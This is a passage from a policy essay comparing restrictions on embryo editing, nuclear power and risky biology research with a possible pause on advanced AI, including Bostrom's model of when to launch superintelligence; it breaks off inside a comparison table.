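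*Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* predicted in 2020 that this law would probably lead Britain to allow changes to the DNA in the nucleus as well. British law still forbids clinics to implant an embryo with altered nuclear DNA, and no government has proposed to change that.

The American rider also blocks mitochondrial donation, and at least one family went abroad because of it. In 2016 John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, announced the birth of a boy after a related procedure that his team completed in Mexico. The FDA told him the next year that he could not offer it in the United States.

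### Who would need heritable editing

IVF clinics can already test embryos for a disease gene and implant a healthy one, so most couples don't need editing. If both parents carry one faulty copy of a gene, and the disease requires two, each embryo has a one in four chance of the disease. With five embryos, the chance that all are affected is about 0.1%. If one parent has a single faulty copy and one copy is enough to cause the disease, the chance that all five are affected is about 3%. Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked in Zimmer's report why anyone would prefer an untested technique to one that clinics have used safely some 15 million times since 1978.

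Embryo screening cannot help when every embryo will inherit the disease, for example when both parents have two faulty copies of the gene. A 2019 analysis of 19 inherited disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that fewer than a dozen of the roughly 3.6 million American births a year could benefit from heritable editing. The 2020 commission thought India might have up to 200 such couples with the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and sub-Saharan Africa perhaps thousands with sickle cell disease.

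Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises the start-up Preventive, would eventually offer embryo editing to older women who produce only two or three embryos. This would make the group of candidates a good deal larger, because if each embryo has a one in two risk, a woman with two embryos has a 25% chance that both are affected. Embryos are too young to test when researchers edit them, so doctors would have to edit healthy embryos along with affected ones, exposing the healthy ones to all the hazards without any benefit.

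Some enthusiasts agree that the medical market is tiny but see enhancement as the purpose of germline editing. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, a biologist and co-founder of Nucleostream, showed a slide describing germline modification as only for enhancement, and said that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. Editing embryos for intelligence is much further off than repairing a single gene, because hundreds or thousands of genes each influence intelligence very slightly, and Egli guesses that researchers could change three to five genes in one embryo. Companies already sell embryo screening for intelligence, though geneticists say the predictions are inaccurate.

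### The start-ups

Three American companies that hope to edit embryos drew public attention in 2025: Preventive, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, and one of its founders, Cathy Tie, launched Origin Genomics the same month to correct genes that cause severe inherited diseases. Origin promises to work only in the United States, under independent ethical review. Preventive, whose investors include Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, says it wants to find out whether editing can be safe. While the rider remains in force, a company that stays in the United States can gather evidence in the laboratory but can't start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so its investors are betting that Congress will eventually drop the rider.

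Others have talked about going abroad. Berry told the Berkeley meeting that a well-funded group could probably implant edited embryos in another country within 12 to 24 months. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Patents are another obstacle. The Broad Institute, which licenses base editing and a newer method called prime editing, forbids its licensees to use them for heritable changes, but a clinic in a country where the institute has no patent might ignore that.

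In June 2025 Amato thought the technique would be ready in three to five years, while the three gene therapy organisations expected the necessary safety research to take much more than a decade. If Amato is right, editing could be ready for patients between 2028 and 2030, five to seven years before the proposed moratorium would end, and the taboo would for the first time be holding back a technique that works.

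### A cap or a halt?

Friction can cap a technology only once it works, and neither human cloning nor heritable gene editing yet works safely in people. The bans have probably prevented some reckless attempts, perhaps including Rebrikov's. But they have not yet kept a good treatment from many people who wanted it, so their success is weak evidence about bans on technologies that are ready to use.

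Human cloning is more likely than heritable gene editing to stay forbidden. Its opponents object to copying a person at all, so better success rates would not satisfy them. Hardly any couples need cloning to have a child, and no country seems to be preparing to allow it.

Most scientific bodies describe the restriction on heritable editing as a halt, but safety is only one of their conditions for ending it. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, repeat the call for a halt of at least ten more years, citing lack of medical need, unproven safety, and unsettled questions of ethics and governance. Hunt heads the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine. Better editing tools would remove only the safety objection, because screening will continue to meet most of the medical need and nobody has said how to tell when society has agreed. The stem cell biologist Paul Knoepfler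 also calls for a temporary moratorium in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026). The bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson want enforceable international rules before any clinical use, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

Most of the national bans have no expiry date, so in most countries safe editing would remain illegal until a legislature acted, as some have for mitochondrial donation. Most likely, a few countries will license editing for couples who have no other way to have a healthy child of their own, some years after researchers show that it is safe. Even then, use would stay very low, mainly because so few couples qualify. A ban on enhancement would be a better candidate for a real cap, since many more parents might want enhancement, but nobody can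 offer it yet.

The prohibition could weaken if one country allowed heritable editing early and the first children seemed healthy. Couples would travel there, as one did to Mexico for mitochondrial donation, and other governments would have to decide whether to punish parents who came home with a baby.

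## Nuclear power: what happens to a technology when few are built

Limiting the use of nuclear power probably also slows its development, because reactors cost billions of dollars and engineers learn much of what they need to know about building them cheaply by building more. Bans on editing embryos, by contrast, leave laboratories free to improve the technique.

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then promoted and regulated nuclear power, forecast that reactors would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. According to *muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, no American reactor begun after 1978 was finished until 2023. People disagree about whether to blame the shortfall on regulators and protesters or on the reactors themselves.

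### The experience curve

The standard formula for the experience curve makes the cost of a unit fall by a steady percentage each time cumulative output doubles:

C(x) = C1 · x^(−b)

The cost of the xth unit is C1·x^(−b), where C1 is the cost of the first unit and b sets how steeply costs fall. Each time the number of units built doubles, the unit cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate. At a learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.32. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth $51.

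The formula relates cost to output, not to time, so it predicts that a technology won't get cheaper if nobody builds it. However, it describes only a correlation. Costs also fall when manufacturers make larger units or borrow ideas from other industries, and falling prices increase output.

### Lang's reversal

Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, fitted experience curves to reactors in seven countries, which together had built 58% of the world's power reactors. He used costs that Jessica Lovering and two colleagues had collected for reactors begun between 1954 and 2015. These are overnight costs, which exclude interest on loans, as if the plant were built in a single night. Lang compared each reactor's cost with the total capacity, in gigawatts (GW), of all reactors begun worldwide up to that point. A large modern reactor produces about one gigawatt.

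In six of the countries, costs fell at first and then rose. They began to rise in the United States when the world total reached 32 GW, in the late 1960s. Lang put the turning point at 64 GW for Canada, France and Germany, and at 100 GW for Japan and India.

| Country | Learning rate before the reversal | Learning rate after it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23% | −94% |
| Canada | 27% | −23% |
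| France | 34% | −28% |
| Germany | 28% | −82% |
| Japan | 35% | −56% |
| India | 7% | −54% |
| South Korea | No reactors yet | 33% |
| All seven | 24% | −23% |

A negative rate means that costs rose. At −94%, American costs nearly doubled each time world capacity doubled.

Lang then estimated that if the early trends had continued to 2015, an American plant would have cost $349 per kilowatt instead of $3,881, or about 9% as much. He also estimated the benefits the world missed, using two scenarios. In the more cautious one, the world keeps opening 30 GW of reactors a year, as it did from 1984 to 1986. By 2015 it has 1,096 GW in operation instead of 383, and the extra electricity replaces coal. That avoids 4.2 million deaths, mostly from air pollution, and 69 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly two years of the world's current emissions from fossil fuels. In the other scenario, construction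 keeps accelerating as it did from 1960 to 1976, which avoids 9.5 million deaths and 174 billion tonnes.

The figure of $349 per kilowatt is hard to believe. A nuclear plant needs turbines, generators and cooling equipment as well as a reactor, and a complete gas-fired plant cost roughly $1,000 per kilowatt at the time. Early learning rates also look better than they were. Reactors grew quickly in the 1960s, so part of the saving came from their size. General Electric and Westinghouse also sold about a dozen early plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them, so the prices paid understate the true cost. The estimate of deaths is more reliable, at least in the cautious scenario, because it depends on how many reactors the world would have built and not directly on their price. It still assumes there would have been demand for them.

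These objections reduce the estimated loss, but the reversal is well established. Lang did not study its causes, but he suspected that the root was public concern about safety, which protesters encouraged, and the rules that governments wrote in response. AI Impacts goes further and says that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive. That is about the ratio of the actual cost to Lang's projection, but the projection assumes half a century of uninterrupted learning, so the ratio does not measure what the rules cost.

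### Why American plants became more expensive

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, found a learning rate of −115% across 107 American plants, meaning that costs rose 115% with each doubling of cumulative American capacity. Costs rose even within each of the four standard designs that Americans built most, and in three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. The increase therefore cannot be explained only by utilities switching designs before they got good at any of them.

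They then divided the cost of one common design into 61 categories and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase. A plant of the same design needed far more people to plan, check and manage the work in 1987 than in 1976.

Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in if the reactor fails. Its dimensions did not change between 1976 and 1987, but the amount of steel workers installed per hour fell by about 40%, and the amount of concrete by about 50%. Productivity fell in American construction generally, but five to six times faster in nuclear construction. Interviews suggested that skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked tools or materials, the site was overcrowded,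 or crews had conflicting schedules.

Most of the increase in the containment's cost between 1976 and 2017 came after 1987, with Westinghouse's new AP1000 design. The AP1000 uses natural air flow to cool the reactor in an emergency, so it depends less on operators. To let the air through, engineers separated the steel shell from the concrete around it, and the steel had to be five times as thick to stand on its own. Research had continued for decades while Americans started almost no plants, and it produced a reactor that is probably safer but was very expensive to build. Perhaps engineers would have found a cheaper design if they had built a few plants during those decades.

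Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the containment's cost increase to direct interference by safety inspection and compliance. Regulation's true share is probably higher, because some design changes also served safety, and frequent rule changes can hurt morale and disrupt schedules in ways that are hard to trace. But the containment accounts for only 3–4% of a plant's direct and indirect costs in their historical data, so the 30% figure may not apply to the whole plant.

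### Regulation, demand and interest

Timing helps to separate the causes. American building costs started to rise in the late 1960s, when safety and environmental rules were multiplying. Electricity demand was still growing by about 7% a year, so weak demand can't have started the rise. After the 1973 oil shock, demand growth fell to 2–3% a year. Utilities that had expected to double their capacity every decade no longer needed to, and they cancelled more than 100 reactors, along with many coal plants. They had almost stopped ordering reactors before the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which people often blame for the collapse.

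Lang and Eash-Gates et al. measured overnight costs, which exclude interest. Interest made up about 35% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65% for those begun a decade later. A plant with an overnight cost of $1 billion would therefore have cost about $1.5 billion in total in the mid-1960s and $2.9 billion a decade later. Interest rates rose in the 1970s, but construction also took longer, so utilities paid interest for more years. Regulation caused some of that delay, and therefore some of the interest, but some utilities also slowed construction because they no longer needed the power.

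Regulation was probably the largest cause of the early rise in building costs, although poor site management contributed a lot. Weak demand was the main reason orders stopped, and interest made every delay more expensive. Nobody has measured all these factors on the same plants, so any more exact split would be a guess.

### France and South Korea

Costs rose more slowly in France, which kept building reactors. After the oil shock, its state-owned utility ordered dozens from one supplier, in a few standard designs, and opponents had little power to stop it. Nuclear power came to supply about 70% of French electricity. After the reversal, costs rose by about 10% with each doubling of France's own capacity, compared with 102% per doubling in the United States. Steady building seems to have limited the rise in French costs without lowering them, although one study that Eash-Gates and colleagues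 cite found savings when the same firm built the same model repeatedly.

France later lost much of that advantage. After 1991 it began no new reactors until Flamanville 3 in 2007. That reactor started supplying power only in December 2024, about twelve years late. Teams had retired and suppliers were out of practice at nuclear work. A construction industry can lose much of its knowledge in 16 years, and experience curves don't account for that loss.

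South Korea is Lang's best evidence that reactors can still get cheaper. It has built them continuously since 1972, and its costs fell 33% with each doubling of cumulative world capacity, or 12% with each doubling of its own. Its first reactors were expensive, so part of the fall may be a newcomer catching up. Eash-Gates and colleagues warn that hardly anyone independent has verified Korean costs. In 2012 investigators discovered that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of reactor parts, so some of the savings may have come from skipped checks.

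### Bans in Italy and Germany

Some countries went beyond costly rules and gave up nuclear power. Italy had four reactors when the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded in 1986. A referendum the next year effectively ended its programme. In 2011, three months after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, about 94% of those who voted rejected the government's plan to start again. Italy did not intend to build either of the reactor types involved in these accidents.

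Italians kept using nuclear electricity after their country stopped producing it. ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026) describes Italy as one of Europe's largest consumers of power from its neighbours' reactors. Europe's farmers similarly rely on imported genetically modified soy. A ban on production may last longer when people can import the product.

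In June 2001 Gerhard Schröder's government in Germany agreed with the power companies to phase out their reactors, which then supplied nearly a third of the country's electricity. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed itself after Fukushima and closed eight within months. The last three shut in April 2023.

Both policies are now under pressure. On 23 September 2026, the Italian Senate voted 81 to 51 to give final approval to a law that allows nuclear power to return. The law authorises no plants and chooses no sites (Pagella Politica, *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato*, 2026). It gives the government 12 months to write rules on licensing, waste and decommissioning. Italy still has no permanent store for its old nuclear waste, and local opposition is likely wherever the government proposes one.

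The Italian government prefers small modular reactors, which would be largely built in factories. Industry estimates put the cost of a 300-megawatt reactor at €3–6 billion, or €10,000–20,000 per kilowatt, excluding grid connections. An adviser at ECCO, an Italian climate research group, expects the new rules mainly to reveal how few investors are interested. If he is right, Italy will still have no nuclear power after the ban ends, and it will be hard to tell how much the ban mattered.

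Germany's nuclear phase-out remains law. The far-right party AfD proposed restarting reactors in March 2026, and CNA's *歐洲能源變局／另類選擇黨欲重啟核電 德國反核世代：不能再走回頭路* (2026) describes firm resistance from Germans who grew up in the anti-nuclear movement. In June a group of former plant managers told the government that a restart was "technically feasible and sensible" (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). The managers are obviously attached to the plants, and a restart gets harder each year as crews dismantle them.

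Phase-outs are weakening faster elsewhere in Europe. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May 2025. Spain's Socialist government, which had planned to close all the country's reactors, postponed the closure of the Almaraz plant by three years, to 2030 (Euronews' *Spain extends Almaraz nuclear plant to 2030, delays closure by 3 years* (2026)). The Socialists then lost the general election of 29 November 2026 to conservative parties that favour nuclear power. Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) notes that energy was not the deciding issue in the vote, and treats Germany as the large remaining uncertainty.

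European politicians began to reconsider nuclear power mainly because gas, one of its substitutes, became scarce and expensive. Germany had counted on Russian gas to back up its wind and solar power, and lost most of that supply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. These reversals support Barnett and colleagues' point about substitutes. But Italy has gone without reactors for more than 35 years, and would not have a new one before the 2030s even if it started quickly.

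### Faster licensing in the United States

The United States never banned nuclear power, so its reforms concern approval rules. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the safety regulator, to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. The agency has since rewritten many of its procedures. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal from the summer of 2026.

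Several narrower changes are final or nearly so. In October the NRC made it easier for companies to reuse safety findings from demonstration reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. It also set schedules for the hearings in which opponents contest a licence, which often took years and should now take about a year, or six months in the simplest cases (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026)). In November the agency announced that its independent committee of safety experts would concentrate on new or significant issues (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)).

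Faster licensing may lower costs less than its supporters hope. Utilities spend relatively little before construction starts, so saving a year then is worth much less than saving a year on a half-finished plant with billions borrowed. The hearing rule also leaves the safety standards unchanged, and a new hearing schedule will not fix slow construction. At Vogtle in Georgia, site of the reactor finished in 2023, and at an abandoned project in South Carolina, workers placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assume. Quicker approval could still help indirectly if it persuades utilities to order several plants of one design close together.

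### The feedback from few plants to slow progress

Limits on a technology's use can also slow its development. If utilities build fewer nuclear plants, builders learn less, so the next plant costs more and utilities order even fewer. AI Impacts thinks this happened to nuclear power from about 1970, and that opposition also prevented small experiments with new designs. As evidence, Heninger notes that China's experimental molten salt reactor follows an American one that ran from 1965 to 1969, and its small pebble-bed reactor follows a German one that started in 1967. Limits on use did not cause all of this stagnation, because the US government dropped its molten salt work partly to concentrate on a rival design.

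The circle of high costs and few orders explains the length of the slump better than its start. Too little building can't have caused the rise in American costs. Worldwide construction starts kept rising until 1976, several years after those costs turned upwards, and Americans finished most of their reactors while costs were climbing. Nor can the negative learning rates mean that experience made builders worse. If it had, building fewer reactors would have kept them cheaper. Something else, such as new rules or badly managed sites, raised costs faster than learning lowered them, and the learning stopped once orders collapsed.

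Rival technologies make the damage worse because they keep improving in the meantime. Suppose that two technologies each cost $100 for the first unit and have a learning rate of 20%. A restriction stops the first at 8 units, while the second reaches 512. The first now costs $51 and the second $13. Even if the government lifts the restriction, buyers will choose the second. The first will never get the orders it needs to catch up, so a restriction meant to be temporary becomes a cap. Nuclear power faces something like this with solar, whose electricity became more than 80% cheaper between 2010 and 2020, though solar panels, unlike reactors, don't work at night.

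The effect should be strongest for technologies that come in large units and that people assemble on site. Large units give builders few chances to learn. Ten gigawatts takes ten large reactors or about 33 small ones. Starting from a single reactor, that is 3.3 doublings against 5, so a 20% learning rate would cut costs to 48% of the first unit's for large reactors and 32% for small ones. This is the argument for small reactors, although they start at a disadvantage because they lose economies of scale. Concorde had the same problem as large reactors, since its makers sold too few to pay for a better version. Assembly on site leaves much of the knowledge with crews and suppliers, who disperse when the work stops.

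The effect should be weak where progress comes from laboratories, as with embryo editing, because experiments are cheap and researchers can publish results without treating patients. People disagree about whether AI developers need to learn from deployment, as reactor builders do, or could make progress mostly in laboratories. A ban can still cut off funding for laboratory work if investors were counting on sales.

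## Pauses that ended, and pauses with no end condition

A cap only has to hold, but a pause meant to give safety researchers more time also has to end, and they have to use the time well. Waiting can erode skills, as it did among nuclear builders during the slump in orders. Biologists have paused dangerous research several times since 1974. Most of those pauses ended, but few had an exit condition, meaning a stated test that ends the pause once researchers pass it.

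### Gene splicing, 1974 to 1982

Recombinant DNA is DNA spliced together from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy it. In 1973 scientists at a conference in New Hampshire worried that splicing might accidentally turn a harmless bacterium into a dangerous one, and they asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the risk. A panel led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, published a letter in July 1974 asking colleagues to postpone certain experiments, such as putting toxin genes or DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The panel also called for NIH guidelines and an international conference. The conference gave the pause a point at which it could end, but the panel set no test for deciding whether it should.

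About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most recombinant DNA work could resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*). The safest experiments needed only ordinary good practice, such as wearing lab coats and not eating at the bench. For the riskiest, researchers had to work behind air locks and shower on the way out. The scientists deferred a few experiments altogether, including any with DNA from highly dangerous germs.

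NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976, with four levels of containment called P1 to P4. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) explains that the rules bound only researchers with NIH funding, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies chose to comply. NIH then relaxed them in stages. By July 1981 it had exempted work with *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain of bacteria that about 80% of studies used. In October 1982 the FDA approved the first recombinant medicine, human insulin made by bacteria. Scientists had first made it in 1978, five years after the technique appeared, so the pause and the guidelines can't have delayed it by more than a few years.

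### What the scientists learned, and who judged it

The seven-month halt produced little new evidence about risk. Its most useful result was the scientists' realisation at Asilomar that they could build bacteria too feeble to survive outside the laboratory, which might make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. In 1976 NIH required that, for a strain to qualify for the safer class, fewer than one bacterium in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA outside laboratory conditions. A strain that Roy Curtiss's team in Alabama had built for the purpose met this standard within months.

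Most of the evidence came later, from research under the guidelines. Infection experts met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 and concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found them far less infectious than the virus. Opponents had sued to stop this experiment but lost in March 1978. Opponents of geoengineering have had more success preventing experiments that might have answered their objections.

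Critics said scientists were regulating themselves. The people who drafted the rules were mostly molecular biologists who wanted to use the technique, and the agenda at Asilomar left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering people. Donald Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time, concedes part of this in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. He says the drafters should have consulted more experts on infection, and that they rejected nearly all control by their own universities. Many of them also resented his decision to hold public hearings. In December 1978 the government added 14 members to the advisory committee, including six who were not biologists.

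But the first rules were too strict, despite self-regulation, and outsiders with the right expertise would probably have loosened them sooner. Fredrickson thought they needed revising within six months, but NIH had included no procedure for changing them. Hearings, lawsuits and an environmental review kept them practically frozen for two and a half years. The version that took effect in January 1979 allowed for regular revisions and even for abolishing the rules.

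The gene-splicing rules are still in force. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH money, rejecting a proposal to make them voluntary. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards and reduces administrative requirements for low-risk work. In half a century nobody has shown that ordinary gene splicing caused an outbreak, so relaxing the rules seems to have been right.

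### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives a germ a new ability, such as spreading more easily or causing worse disease. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. After a public outcry, 39 flu researchers announced a pause in January 2012. In 2014, after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, the American government stopped funding gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. President Trump ordered a wider suspension in May 2025. Nearly all these pauses lasted longer than planned.

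| Pause | Planned end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, July 1974 | An international conference | Most work resumed after seven months |
| Bird flu, January 2012 | After 60 days | Researchers ended it after a year |
| US funding, October 2014 | When the government adopted a new policy | NIH ended it after three years and two months |
| US suspension, May 2025 | A new policy within 120 days | The policy came after 441 days, and projects stayed suspended |

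The flu researchers spent their year-long pause mainly defending the work in public while governments reviewed laboratory standards. They then decided for themselves that the pause had served its purpose. During the longer American pause, the government commissioned a risk assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy. Gryphon's report ran to more than 1,000 pages, but the firm found little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes.

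Expert estimates of the risk differed by a factor of at least three million. Early in that pause, the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance of causing a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year that a laboratory did such work on flu. Fouchier replied that his own laboratory would cause one less than once in 33 billion years. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 because the government had written a review procedure, though the dispute over the risk was unresolved. Under that procedure, a committee in the health department had to review the riskiest projects before NIH could fund them. By early 2023 the committee had reviewed three projects.

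The scope of the American pause also depended on who interpreted it. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes a project that NIH staff flagged in 2016. EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit, wanted to alter coronaviruses with colleagues in Wuhan. NIH decided, largely on EcoHealth's own assurances, that the pause did not cover the work.

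### The suspension of 2025

Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute drew up a list of projects that might fall under Trump's order, then removed those they judged safe enough. According to OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, made them submit the full list. Huxiu reports that the government paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. NIH accepted no requests for exceptions.

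The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026), came out on 20 July 2026. It bars federal money for experiments that have a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a germ that spreads more easily, and that could seriously harm society. It also bars money for creating mirror organisms, which gives the scientists' 2024 call some official force. An independent body will review borderline projects and advise the funding agencies, which make the final decision.

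The wording leaves a lot of room for judgement. Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, thinks the policy could turn out too strict or too lax, according to Huxiu. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks its purpose is to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy will weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

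The 2025 suspension, like the two earlier virus pauses, has led to new rules but little new knowledge about risk. Trump asked for a policy but did not ask anyone to measure how often such research goes wrong. The projects stay suspended until the agencies issue detailed guidance and the review body is operating. The agencies were due to put the policy into effect in mid-November 2026, 18 months after the order.

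### What an exit condition needs

A useful exit condition includes a measurable test. Biologists developing the Curtiss strain knew what to build because they had a target of one in 100 million. By contrast, the FAA named no acceptable noise level when it banned supersonic flight over land in 1973, so aircraft designers had no target to meet. The EU's halt on new modified crops ended once labelling and tracing rules were in force, but that condition was unrelated to the crops' safety, and hardly any farmers gained a new crop from the halt's end.

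Someone also has to judge whether researchers have passed the test. The people who understand the evidence often want to resume the work, as at Asilomar, and officials who fear blame have reason never to allow it. The gene-splicing committee worked better after 1978, when it combined specialists with outsiders, met in public and followed a set procedure. Naming the judge in advance also prevents arguments like the one that followed the 2025 order, when NIH's staff and leaders disagreed about who should decide.

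The third requirement is a date for review, because officials can otherwise put off a decision indefinitely. But a date achieves little on its own. The American rider against editing embryos lapses every year, and Congress has renewed it each time since 2015 without agreeing on what would make it unnecessary. The 2026 policy on viruses requires a review at least every four years, which must consider new risks and problems in carrying out the policy, but not whether any banned experiment has become safe enough to fund.

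It also matters what happens if nobody decides by the date. A deadlocked committee can end the halt before the work is safe if the default is to lapse, or make it permanent if the default is to continue. People who think the technology could cause a catastrophe will want the halt to continue by default, while those who mainly fear losing the benefits will want it to lapse.

### The fear that an AI pause would never end

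The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to publicize the dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), now also worries about stopping for too long. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he warns that a brief moratorium could turn into one that "calcifies into a de facto permaban".

He begins with a simple model that counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence could cure ageing and give them about 1,400 years, the average if people kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability p of killing everyone, their expected remaining life is (1 − p) × 1,400 years. That exceeds 40 years whenever p is below 97%, so in this model they are better off accepting any risk below that level than never building superintelligence.

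Waiting still makes sense while safety research reduces the risk fast enough to make up for the people who die in the meantime. Let m0 be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m1 the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that developers should launch when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

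If research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.22 and p* is about 10%. Reaching p* then takes about seven years from a starting risk of 50%, or about three years from 20%.

In the same model, whether a pause is worth trying depends on the starting risk and the chance that the pause becomes permanent. With a starting risk of 50%, an immediate launch gives people 700 expected years, a pause that ends on time gives about 1,060, and a permanent ban gives 40. The pause is therefore worth trying if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 35%. With a starting risk of 20%, an immediate launch gives 1,120 years, a pause that ends on time gives 1,170, and a permanent ban gives 40, so the pause is worth trying only if that chance is below about 4%. Two people who accept the model's assumptions could still disagree about a pause because one thinks AI is more dangerous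 or trusts governments more to lift a ban.

Bostrom suggests how a pause might go on forever. A government could keep postponing a launch date, much as a swimmer who dreads cold water can decide each minute to go in a minute later. The people in charge may also always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, even after the original decision-makers have been replaced. He thinks competition would probably prevent an endless pause, but he worries more about one under a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion.

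The risk of a pause becoming permanent therefore depends on who imposes it. If a leading company stops voluntarily, the pause ends when its rivals catch up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it grew out of a political movement that stigmatized AI itself. A strictly enforced worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development would have to stop everywhere. Bostrom thinks a rule allowing AI once it meets safety standards might be better in theory, but that it would be hard to write precise enough criteria.

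In one of his models, a system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. If the risk stayed at 20%, the system would pass five tests in a row 33% of the time. At 10%, it would do so 59% of the time. A regulator would therefore learn little from five passes about whether the risk was 10% or 20%.

### The fear that it would end too soon

People who think AI could cause extinction reply that ending a pause too early is the worse mistake, because a later government can lift a ban but nobody can undo extinction. Bostrom's own model partly supports them. With a starting risk of 50%, people lose about 360 expected years if AI is launched seven years too early and about 95 if it is launched seven years too late. A pause would have to last about 29 years before it did more harm than launching at once. But if the starting risk were below 10%, the best choice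 in the model would be to launch without a pause.

Counting future generations strengthens the case for waiting. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work on delayed technology found that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. But a permanent ban would deprive those generations of whatever AI could give them, so counting them does not justify waiting forever. Soares and Yudkowsky want a treaty of unlimited duration, though Bostrom says they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. If so, their treaty also needs a condition for ending it.

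The record also suggests that pauses are more likely to end too soon than to last too long, at least for research that scientists badly want to do. According to Fredrickson, scientists were starting to disregard their voluntary agreements by the spring of 1976, little more than a year after Asilomar. The flu researchers and the American government both resumed work without resolving how dangerous it was. AI companies have far more money at stake than virologists do, and a longer pause would cost them more. The restrictions that lasted for decades mostly applied to technologies with close substitutes or few determined customers.

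A worldwide ban on advanced AI would probably be hard to sustain for those reasons. If governments sustained it anyway, they would lose one of the usual pressures to reconsider, which is the example of countries that use the technology. Europeans can see what modified crops do for American farmers, and Italians can buy French nuclear power. Nobody could see what a forbidden AI might have done, so governments would be safer agreeing on the exit condition before the ban began.

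## How AI resembles and differs from the capped technologies

Only three of the six older technologies clearly met a lasting cap: modified crops in EU fields, irradiated spices in Europe and nuclear power in Italy. The table compares all six with AI, and its last row marks the features those three caps shared.

| Technology | Close substitute | Payoff | Who gains most | Visibility | Who must agree | Leakage | Harm, real or feared | Lasting cap? |
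|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliners | Ordinary jets | Hours saved per trip | Rich travellers | Obvious from the boom | Each country on the route | Flights over the sea | Grows with the number of flights | Doubtful, as cost explains most of it |
| Food irradiation | Steam, cooking | Small, immediate | The public, through less illness | A few plants, labelled food | One country, or its shops | Little | None shown | Yes, for spices in Europe |
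| Modified crops | Ordinary seed | Modest, within a season | Farmers, seed companies | Tests detect them | One country or the EU | Imported animal feed | Grows with the area planted | Yes, in EU fields |
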